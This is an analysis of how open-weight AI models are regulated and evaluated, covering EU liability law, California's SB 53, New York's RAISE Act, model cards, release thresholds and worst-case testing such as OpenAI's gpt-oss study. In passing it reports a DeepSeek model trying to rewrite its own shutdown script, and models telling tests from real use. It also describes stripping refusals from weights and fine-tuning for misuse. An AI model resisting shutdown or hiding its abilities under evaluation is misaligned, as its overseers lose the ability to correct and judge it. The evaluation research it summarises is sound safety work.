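### Enforcement and developers outside the EU

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and ask a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. Recalling an open-weight model could do little more than remove its official pages.

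According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fall short. By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have announced no fine or formal case against any provider of an open-weight model. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

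The Act applies to any provider that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and uploading weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as supplying them. Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, therefore has duties under the Act. Collecting a fine abroad could be as hard as collecting damages, but the Commission has some influence over a company that wants European customers for its hosted service.

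A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider if its licence clearly excludes the EU, including any use of the model in products meant for the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider instead, and may have to document a model it didn't train. Meta's Llama 4 licence withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but it still allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with those models, so the exclusion may not have been complete enough to keep Meta from being the provider.

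### The new Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, who depend largely on national law that the EU has partly harmonised. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. As usual in product liability, a victim must prove a defect and a causal link but not carelessness. Courts can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

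The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The preamble also says that information, such as e-books or bare source code, is not a product. Weights are probably software, because a computer runs a model by calculating with them, but a developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, before the Directive began to apply, so claims over that release fall under the older rules, which do not mention software.

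Article 2 of the Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Supply by a nonprofit will usually qualify, and uploading software to an open repository isn't commercial in itself. Charging a price is commercial, and so is collecting personal data for most purposes other than security. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. Free supply can be commercial under the Directive, so such a company shouldn't count on the exclusion. Its status under the AI Act doesn't determine whether the exclusion applies, because the Commission's guidelines on that Act expressly do not apply to liability law.

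Suppose a university publishes a model free of charge, and a company in Milan builds it into an app that calculates insulin doses. The model makes an error that puts a patient in a coma. The company must compensate the patient, even though the defect was in the university's model. The patient has no claim against the university under the Directive. If a commercial developer had supplied the model instead, the patient could claim the full amount from either the developer or the company, and the two would then have to divide the cost. A disclaimer in the model's licence would not affect the patient's claim.

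The Directive is less useful against deliberate misuse. If the extortionist in the Calder case had attacked a clinic in Lille, the clinic could not have claimed compensation, because only natural persons can. The Directive also doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. A patient whose health suffered could claim, and the extortionist's crime would not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect had also contributed to the harm. But the patient would have the same difficulty showing that the model was defective as under American law.

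The firm in Lyon might be more exposed under the Directive than under the AI Act. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as its manufacturer. The Directive has no one-third test. Where no more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen, and increases the risk. A small fine-tune that damages a model's refusals could qualify.

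### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on negligence. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore remain subject to each country's rules.

The proposal would have made carelessness easier to prove without creating a new duty of care. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty caused an AI system's output if the claimant proved that the breach had occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the claimant would have found it excessively difficult to prove the link between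 the breach and the output.

Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, so the clinic in Lille might have had a claim. It would have had to show that the model carried out the attack, because the proposal did not cover cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person acted on it. The clinic would also have had to identify the model, and the chat site had kept no logs. The presumption would not have helped with this, because it was meant for victims who couldn't see how a developer's mistake had affected an AI system's behaviour.

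## Duties to disclose what a model can do

Until a model's weights are public, its developer usually knows far more than anyone else about what the model can do. Capability disclosure, which means telling others what tests found, serves three audiences with different needs.

The public needs enough information to judge whether a developer's claims are believable, and people who defend computer systems need to know what attacks to expect. A regulator needs the details, including any that would be unsafe to publish, so it can check the developer's reasoning. Downstream users, such as the firm in Lyon that adapted Calder-1, need to know how the model behaves without the developer's filters, how easily fine-tuning damages its refusals, and which safeguards to add.

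Test results obtained with a provider's filters active can mislead people who download the model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters active and 40% of the time without them. The filters are not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model should plan for the higher figure.

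### What California and New York require

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". SB 53 relies on transparency and doesn't forbid any release or prescribe any particular test. New York's RAISE Act takes much of its wording from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the law firm Wiley explains it in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

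| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
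| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and what they do when a model may have crossed one.

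Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
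- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers only some of the misuse that open weights make possible. It includes a terrorist getting weapons advice from a downloaded model, but it seems to exclude an extortionist directing a model through a computer break-in, however large the damage, because a person is supervising the attack. A large developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about how much its model helps human hackers.

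California's definition excludes risks from information that the public can find in substantially similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model. So a developer can't leave out a risk just because a rival's open-weight model gives the same help.

The penalties are small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest developer that counts as large. California's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its basic report faces no fine under the Act. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and New York's law also gives victims no right to sue.

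### Which open-weight developers the laws reach

SB 53 applies to open releases because it defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes a public download. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can give outside testers the weights before it has to issue a report.

However, few open-weight models are large enough. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that only a few known closed models had passed 10^26 operations or were expected to. By the standard estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active weights, would reach the threshold after

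10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or 160 trillion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about a tenth of that. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could raise the total, but K3.1 Pro probably still falls short. Calder-1, at 6 × 10^24 operations, would be far below the line.

The compute test applies to each model separately, so a company that trains huge closed models may be a large frontier developer and still owe no transparency report for a small open-weight one. Most downstream modifiers are also exempt, because a person becomes a frontier developer only by using enough computing to meet the test themselves. For example, someone who spends an afternoon training a covered model to stop refusing requests has no duty to file a report.

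Neither law exempts foreign companies. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, and New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating "in whole or in part" in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so it would have to provide the full report for a sufficiently large model it released to New Yorkers. Younger Chinese companies may fall below the revenue threshold, and a penalty would be hard to collect from any that have no American assets.

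Another weakness of SB 53 is that it lets a developer publish its report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may find a serious mistake in the report only after the weights can no longer be recalled.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it.

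Congress has not overridden state laws on AI development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but that nobody has formally introduced it. In early December 2026, SB 53 therefore remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January. States have continued to legislate, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third to enact a law on frontier models.

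### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's guidance says more about open models. In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee working under the country's internet regulator, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit.

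Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants open-source developers and communities to work together on clearer rules for disclosing risks, definitions of prohibited uses, and security duties to prevent misuse. These measures could cover many models too small for the American laws, since the framework grades risk by factors such as the setting, the level of intelligence and the scale of use.

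The framework is not a law, though, and a company would not be fined just for ignoring its advice on disclosure. Its stated purpose, given in the preface, is to build consensus on how to prevent and manage AI risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, described the previous version as a "standards roadmap", which suggests that the framework's influence comes from the standards it may lead to. Developers that expect a recommendation to become a compulsory standard have a reason to adopt it early.

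The testing that would make such disclosures reliable is also incomplete. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's technical centre says that regular professional testing of safety guardrails and of open-source components for backdoors is still lacking and urgently needed. Another expert describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

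### What model cards leave out

For most open-weight models, developers decide what to disclose, and usually put it in a model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 376 had safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable-use policy.

The researchers also searched the cards for words related to 12 kinds of risk. They found terms from the information security list for 288 models and from the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear list for 256. These figures probably overstate how many cards discuss those risks. Both lists include "capabilities", a word that might appear in any advertisement for a model, so a card could count towards both totals without mentioning hacking or weapons. The number of safety terms had almost no relation to a model's popularity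 and depended more on which company had written the card.

Two omissions from model cards matter most to people who build on a model. Many developers warn that their model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they tested or under what conditions the safeguards failed. Many also don't disclose which other models they used in developing it, for example to write training examples or grade its answers, so downstream developers can't tell where its refusal behavior came from or what flaws it may have inherited.

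Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for models. It would record which models a model was derived from, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it responded to direct harmful requests, role-play and gradual escalation. Anyone who published a derivative would have to update or replace the card. The researchers also want standard acceptable-use policies, and a version of the Apache licence rewritten for models with such a policy attached.

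One objection is that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail because people don't read or understand them. The researchers reply that model cards are for technically capable developers. That is a fair answer for the firm in Lyon, but less so for a small business that installs a ready-made chatbot. A more serious problem is that the proposed card makes numerical safety benchmarks optional and concentrates on refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove. A developer could fill in most of the card without revealing how dangerous the model would be once its refusals are removed.

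Existing releases vary in how much they disclose. OpenAI published a study alongside gpt-oss-120b in which its researchers deliberately tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse. Tse and colleagues cite the study as an example of comparing a modified model with existing open and closed ones. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mentioned it, so people could download Qwen without learning about it. OpenAI's study is more useful for judging misuse than Qwen's policy or the advice to deployers in Meta's Muse Glimmer card, because it examines the model as an attacker might alter it.

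### Whether publishing the results helps attackers

Suppose Calder had removed Calder-1's refusals before release and tested the model on 20 imitation clinic networks, and it had broken into 14 of them, usually through outdated remote-access software. If Calder published the results, the clinic in Ohio would have a strong reason to update its software, and the firm in Lyon would know that damaged refusals could be dangerous. A security company could decide whether the model was good enough for its own testers. But the extortionist would also learn that Calder-1 was a good choice and which weakness to try first.

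How much this helps the extortionist depends on what else is public. A skilled attacker can download several models and compare them, and outside testers also publish rankings, as AISI did when it compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5. An overall score from Calder would therefore give attackers little new information, except for unskilled criminals choosing between models that nobody else had tested. Details of the method are more sensitive, because the prompts, the training examples that removed the refusals, and the exact steps of a successful attack would save even a competent attacker some work. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that includes the "most effective bypass method", which would be risky to describe in much detail.

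People who find a flaw in ordinary software often report it privately and wait for a repair before publishing. With an open-weight model, the repairs that matter are to the systems it could be used to attack. Detailed results are therefore most useful to hospitals and software makers before the weights are released, when Calder could share them privately and attackers would not yet have the model.

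Developers also have their own reasons to be vague, such as avoiding embarrassment and lawsuits, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has withheld information to protect the public or itself.

A confidential annex would let a regulator check what a developer redacts from its public report. SB 53 allows redactions for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets, but the developer must describe and justify them and keep the full text for five years. The developer has no routine duty to send the redacted passages to the state. Large developers do submit confidential summaries, normally every three months, but these cover only risks from their internal use of models. Officials could therefore know more about a model that stays private than about one whose weights are public. New York's new office may be able to fix this, because it can make rules that require additional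 reporting. Even a full confidential report wouldn't help downstream users, because they wouldn't see it.

Publishing only a summary level, such as "high" cyber ability, would at least reach defenders such as clinics. But SB 53 lets each company define its own thresholds, so one developer's "high" may be another's "medium". Criminals could also use the label to identify a powerful model, while a clinic could not use it to work out what to repair.

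Independent testers can examine the sensitive material and publish a conclusion that people have more reason to trust. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far it involved such testers, but does not require it to involve any. Testers need the developer to give them access before release, but afterwards anyone with enough computing power can test the weights without permission. Testers may also have ties to the industry. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, which publishes such models, though it also reported unfavorable findings about a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

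## Capability thresholds for publishing weights

A developer can disclose everything it knows about a dangerous model and still publish the weights. A release threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, above which the developer keeps the weights private. A red line is an outcome or capability level that a developer or government considers unacceptable, so reaching it stops the release instead of adding conditions to it.

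Compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 operations and California's 10^26, determine which models the rules cover. They measure the computing that went into a model rather than what it can do. Other thresholds only trigger more safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a hosted model, that can mean adding stricter filters and closer monitoring before release. Developers can't enforce those safeguards once the weights are published, so the same rule can amount to a ban on open release unless the developer finds one that still works after publication.

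### Why the line sits lower for open weights

The framework by Tse and colleagues argues that a model should count as too dangerous to publish at a lower level of capability than would rule out a hosted service. Concordia AI's co-author, Z.ai, has a commercial interest in where the line falls, since it publishes open-weight models itself. The argument has four premises:

1. People run a published model in settings the developer doesn't control, so a given capability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops (deployment environment).
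2. Publication gives every kind of attacker access at once, with no way to admit some people and exclude others (threat source).
3. Attackers can train the model further, so the capability that counts is the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the weights (enabling capability).
4. A society can absorb only a limited amount of harm, depending on things like its computer security and whether laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA (societal resilience).

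A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. Publishing the weights increases the first three, so an open-weight model crosses the threshold sooner than a closed one.

Some practical evidence supports the first premise. OpenAI told the US government that it had disrupted groups using its hosted models to assist hacking operations, and that it could not have done so if they had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

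The second premise needs qualifying for the largest models, which are expensive to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues accept that this concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers, but they reply that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. In the hypothetical clinic case, someone did this to Calder's model, and a chat site then hosted the modified version, so the extortionist didn't have to pay to run it.

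The third premise seems the strongest, though it also applies to closed models that customers can fine-tune.

The fourth could work in the opposite direction, because defenders can also use open weights on their own machines without asking permission. If a release strengthened defences faster than it helped attackers, the threshold would not need to be lower. Tse and colleagues leave open whether this would happen, so their conclusion depends partly on an empirical question that nobody has settled.

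Suppose Calder has a 100-point test of hacking ability and a limit of 60. The version of Calder-1 that it plans to publish scores 45, partly because it refuses some of the tasks. A specialist team then removes the refusals and trains the model on break-ins, which raises the score to 63. Calder-1 would pass as a hosted service with working safeguards, because customers get the 45-point version, but it would fail as a download because anyone who can repeat the team's work gets the 63-point version. Calder tested only the version it planned to publish, so it would have seen the 45 and released the weights.

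The modification added 18 points, so a limit of 60 after modification is the same as a limit of 42 on the model as shipped. Calder would have to modify and test each new model rather than reuse the 18-point figure, because Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

A developer could also set the limit for modified models below 60, but it should explain what the extra margin is for. Otherwise, it may count the loss of safeguards twice. One good reason for the margin is that attackers will have better tools next year than the testers have now.

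### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Full release, with documentation and whatever monitoring is possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted version while the developer evaluates publication |
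| Red | The model crosses a red line | The developer suspends or postpones release and re-evaluates the model |

If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't recall the weights. Hosting platforms, defenders and governments then have to limit the damage.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because the usual measures at this level are the hosted-service controls that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. A yellow model should therefore stay off public download sites until new tests or better defences move it into the green zone. The framework is less strict. It offers a range of release options and cites Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example.

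The framework also sets no numerical thresholds of its own. It takes its red lines from a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. Developers are then meant to weigh the four factors together in a "holistic judgment", so two careful companies could put the same model in different zones.

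### What developers commit to

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, is more specific. It sorts models into three levels of risk before safeguards (moderate or lower, high, and critical). A model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, for example through hacking or a chemical or biological weapon. Meta may deploy such a model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

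For hacking, Meta starts with simple challenges in which the model has to break into a single machine or solve a puzzle. If it scores at least 75% in any category when it has ten attempts at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and tests it on harder ones. This first step is easy to trigger. If attempts are independent and succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

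1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. The high rating becomes final if, for example, the model gets through a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

Before publishing weights, Meta also trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do, and it assumes that attackers can retrain the model. Taken strictly, this assumption should stop Meta from publishing almost any high-risk model, since no known safeguard reliably withstands retraining. But in Meta's numerical example of an adequate biological safeguard, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of bioweapons questions, and 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. Passing this test would offer little protection once the model can be downloaded,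 because anyone can then remove its refusals. Meta says it may require more where the form of deployment adds risk.

OpenAI applied its ordinary "High" threshold to gpt-oss-120b, but tested a version it had fine-tuned for misuse with its own training tools. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, concluded that even this version stayed below High for biological, chemical and cyber risk.

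OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that it might add a little but would not advance them substantially. Releasing the weights of OpenAI's best models today would probably advance those abilities substantially. In 2026 OpenAI was preparing for models with hacking abilities near "Critical", the level above High.

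Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, has no fixed capability threshold for publishing weights. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes asking whether the model is safe and whether the people who would have to defend against it are ready, then choosing "the most open option the evidence supports".

For Inkling, the company mainly considered whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that significant added risk was unlikely.

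| Developer | Who decides | What should stop the weights from being published |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | High or critical risk that safeguards have not reduced to moderate |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | High capability after fine-tuning for misuse, unless OpenAI can sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The company, with no named role | Evidence of material added risk, or defenders who are not ready |
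| Z.ai | No named role in its framework with Concordia AI | Crossing a red line, though the framework only makes recommendations |

In each case the company that built the model makes the final decision. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab involve outside experts or testers, but neither gives them a veto.

### Whether a threshold has stopped a release

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced that it abandoned an open release because a model crossed the developer's capability threshold. A company could have abandoned one before making its plans public. The publicly known cases are delays or decisions with several possible motives.

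OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, said the delay might set an important precedent for testing before release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August.

Meta's Muse Spark models come closer to the invented score. In July 2026, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* stated that Meta could not rule out high risk in the chemical, biological and cyber domains before safeguards were applied. Meta released that model as a hosted service with safeguards. In October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model from the same family, after extra safety training. Meta said Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds for release and showed "strong safeguards".

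That is reassuring if Meta found that the model's underlying abilities posed only moderate risk, but much less so if the result depended on the model's refusals. Meta published detailed results in the model card, but had only promised a full evaluation report when it released the weights.

Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. A company that sells access to its best model also has a commercial reason to keep its weights private, so outsiders can't tell how much the threshold mattered.

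### Staged and tiered release

Developers have options between publishing a model to everyone and keeping it private. In a staged release, a developer widens access over time, for example from vetted testers to customers using a hosted version and then to the public. A tiered system gives different people different kinds of access, and some models may never reach the most open tier.

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded the safety threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier,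 which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The proposal is based on a survey of company practice, which found large differences between companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, without the kind of assessment that had led to Anthropic's warning. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

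Özcan and colleagues also noted that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. They found that Meta had released Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta has since committed to publishing a report on each frontier model it releases. The survey dates from July 2025 (preprint February 2026), so other details may also have changed.

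Staged release is most useful when people act between the stages, as hospitals could have done by making repairs with early access to Calder-1. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and vetted defenders as intermediate steps, and warns that the stages must move quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant.

However, when a staged release ends with publishing the weights, that last step is as irreversible as publishing them immediately. Months of good behavior by users of a hosted model are weak evidence of what people will do once they can retrain it. Restricted downloads can also leak. In 2023, Meta tried to remove unofficial copies of Llama that came from a release meant only for approved researchers.

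### Rivals, small steps and movable lines

Developers often object that rivals will release similar models anyway, so holding back loses them users and protects nobody. When Meta returned to open weights in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg presented its open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026). Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released their own models within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations.

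This is a good argument for a developer whose model only matches what people can already download, but it doesn't help whoever publishes first at a new level. Kimi K3.1 Pro took the lead among open-weight models, so Moonshot probably couldn't point to an equal one already available. Two models with the same score may also differ in how easy they are to misuse. Thinking Machines Lab therefore considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling is accessible, customisable and able to handle images and sound.

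Small increases in capability can add up over successive releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on Calder's test after modification, and every developer accepts a release that raises the record by no more than three points. If the next four models score 53, 56, 59 and 62, each meets the three-point rule, but the last exceeds Calder's limit of 60. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

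A fixed limit would have prevented the fourth model's release, which is a reason to use one alongside the comparison with existing models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But if one developer ignores the limit and publishes a model that scores 62, the next developer with a 62-point model can fairly say that releasing it changes little. A fixed limit works much better when all the leading developers observe it.

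The most damaging objection is that a developer can change thresholds it set itself. In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the measure for a high-risk model was "Do not release" and for a critical one "Stop". The April 2026 version changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". A model now only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be rated high-risk, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. More models should therefore count as high-risk, but the rating no longer rules out release. Nothing suggests that Meta made the change to release a particular model, but it didn't need anyone else's agreement. By October, Meta was using a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

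AiNews reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says any adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would keep its safeguards "more protective". It is unclear what the second promise could mean for a downloaded model.

Some changes to a threshold are justified. The reasoning of Tse and colleagues implies that a threshold should rise if hospitals have repaired the weaknesses a model exploits, and fall if defences deteriorate. Outsiders need evidence of this, such as repair rates, to tell a justified change from one that merely suits the company. California's SB 53 leaves the thresholds to each company, so it doesn't settle which changes are justified.

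Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes lead the work on thresholds and testing methods, together with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. This would make it harder for a company to relax a limit just before a launch. But the institutes have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues describe Britain's institute as strongly committed to testing advanced models and Singapore's as more concerned with particular applications. They consider the future of the American institute uncertain.

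## Testing a model for its worst-case use

A capability threshold does little good if the developer tests only the model it plans to publish, with its refusals in place, as most developers do. A worst-case evaluation measures what a capable misuser could get from the weights after modifying them. In the Calder example, the model scored 45 for hacking with its refusals in place and 63 in the worst-case evaluation, which put it over the limit of 60.

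### Why an ordinary test gives only a lower bound

Breaking into a test network shows that a model has at least that ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it. The model may have refused, run out of time or needed a tool that an attacker would have supplied. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models can increasingly tell a test from real use, which makes a poor score even harder to interpret.

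Attackers can use the model as shipped or change it first, so their best result can't be worse than the shipped model's. Testers who modify the model explore some of the same options. Leaving aside random variation, and assuming that attackers can eventually do whatever the testers did,

score as shipped ≤ best score the testers reach ≤ best score any attacker could reach.

A worst-case evaluation therefore raises the lower bound. Tse and colleagues say it can also help set an upper bound, which is reasonable if the testers have better tools and more money than any likely attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe their own attacks on models as giving only a lower bound. Their interpretation is safer for published weights, because people will still have the weights when better tools exist.

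Testers choose a dangerous field and decide what kind of attacker to imitate. They prepare a version of the model that doesn't refuse, train it further in that field, give it suitable tools and let it try each task several times. Then they compare its scores with a threshold and with other models' scores. Many of the biology tasks are harmless stand-ins, such as finding a mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure.

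*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case testing is necessary for open-weight models but uncommon, and that nobody has settled how to do it rigorously. When AISI compared open and closed models at hacking in July 2026, it didn't tune the open-weight models for the task, and it warned that its results probably understated their maximum ability slightly.

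### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed worst-case evaluation in August 2025, together with the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, imitated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and extra training was unlikely to change this.

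The team trained the biology version to answer specialist questions using a web browser. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program or system. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. They also compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

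| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that textbooks rarely contain | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols written by experts | Worse | Clearly better |
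| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Equal, at zero | Not compared |

An ordinary test can be misleading because it doesn't measure what a model can do after modification. On questions that required long written answers, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After modification, the model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training on that skill.

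Modifying the model made little difference to its hacking ability. The original hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so removing refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too soon or managing time badly. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

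Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's potential. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and an attacker might restore dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't modify the rival open-weight models, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was by comparison.

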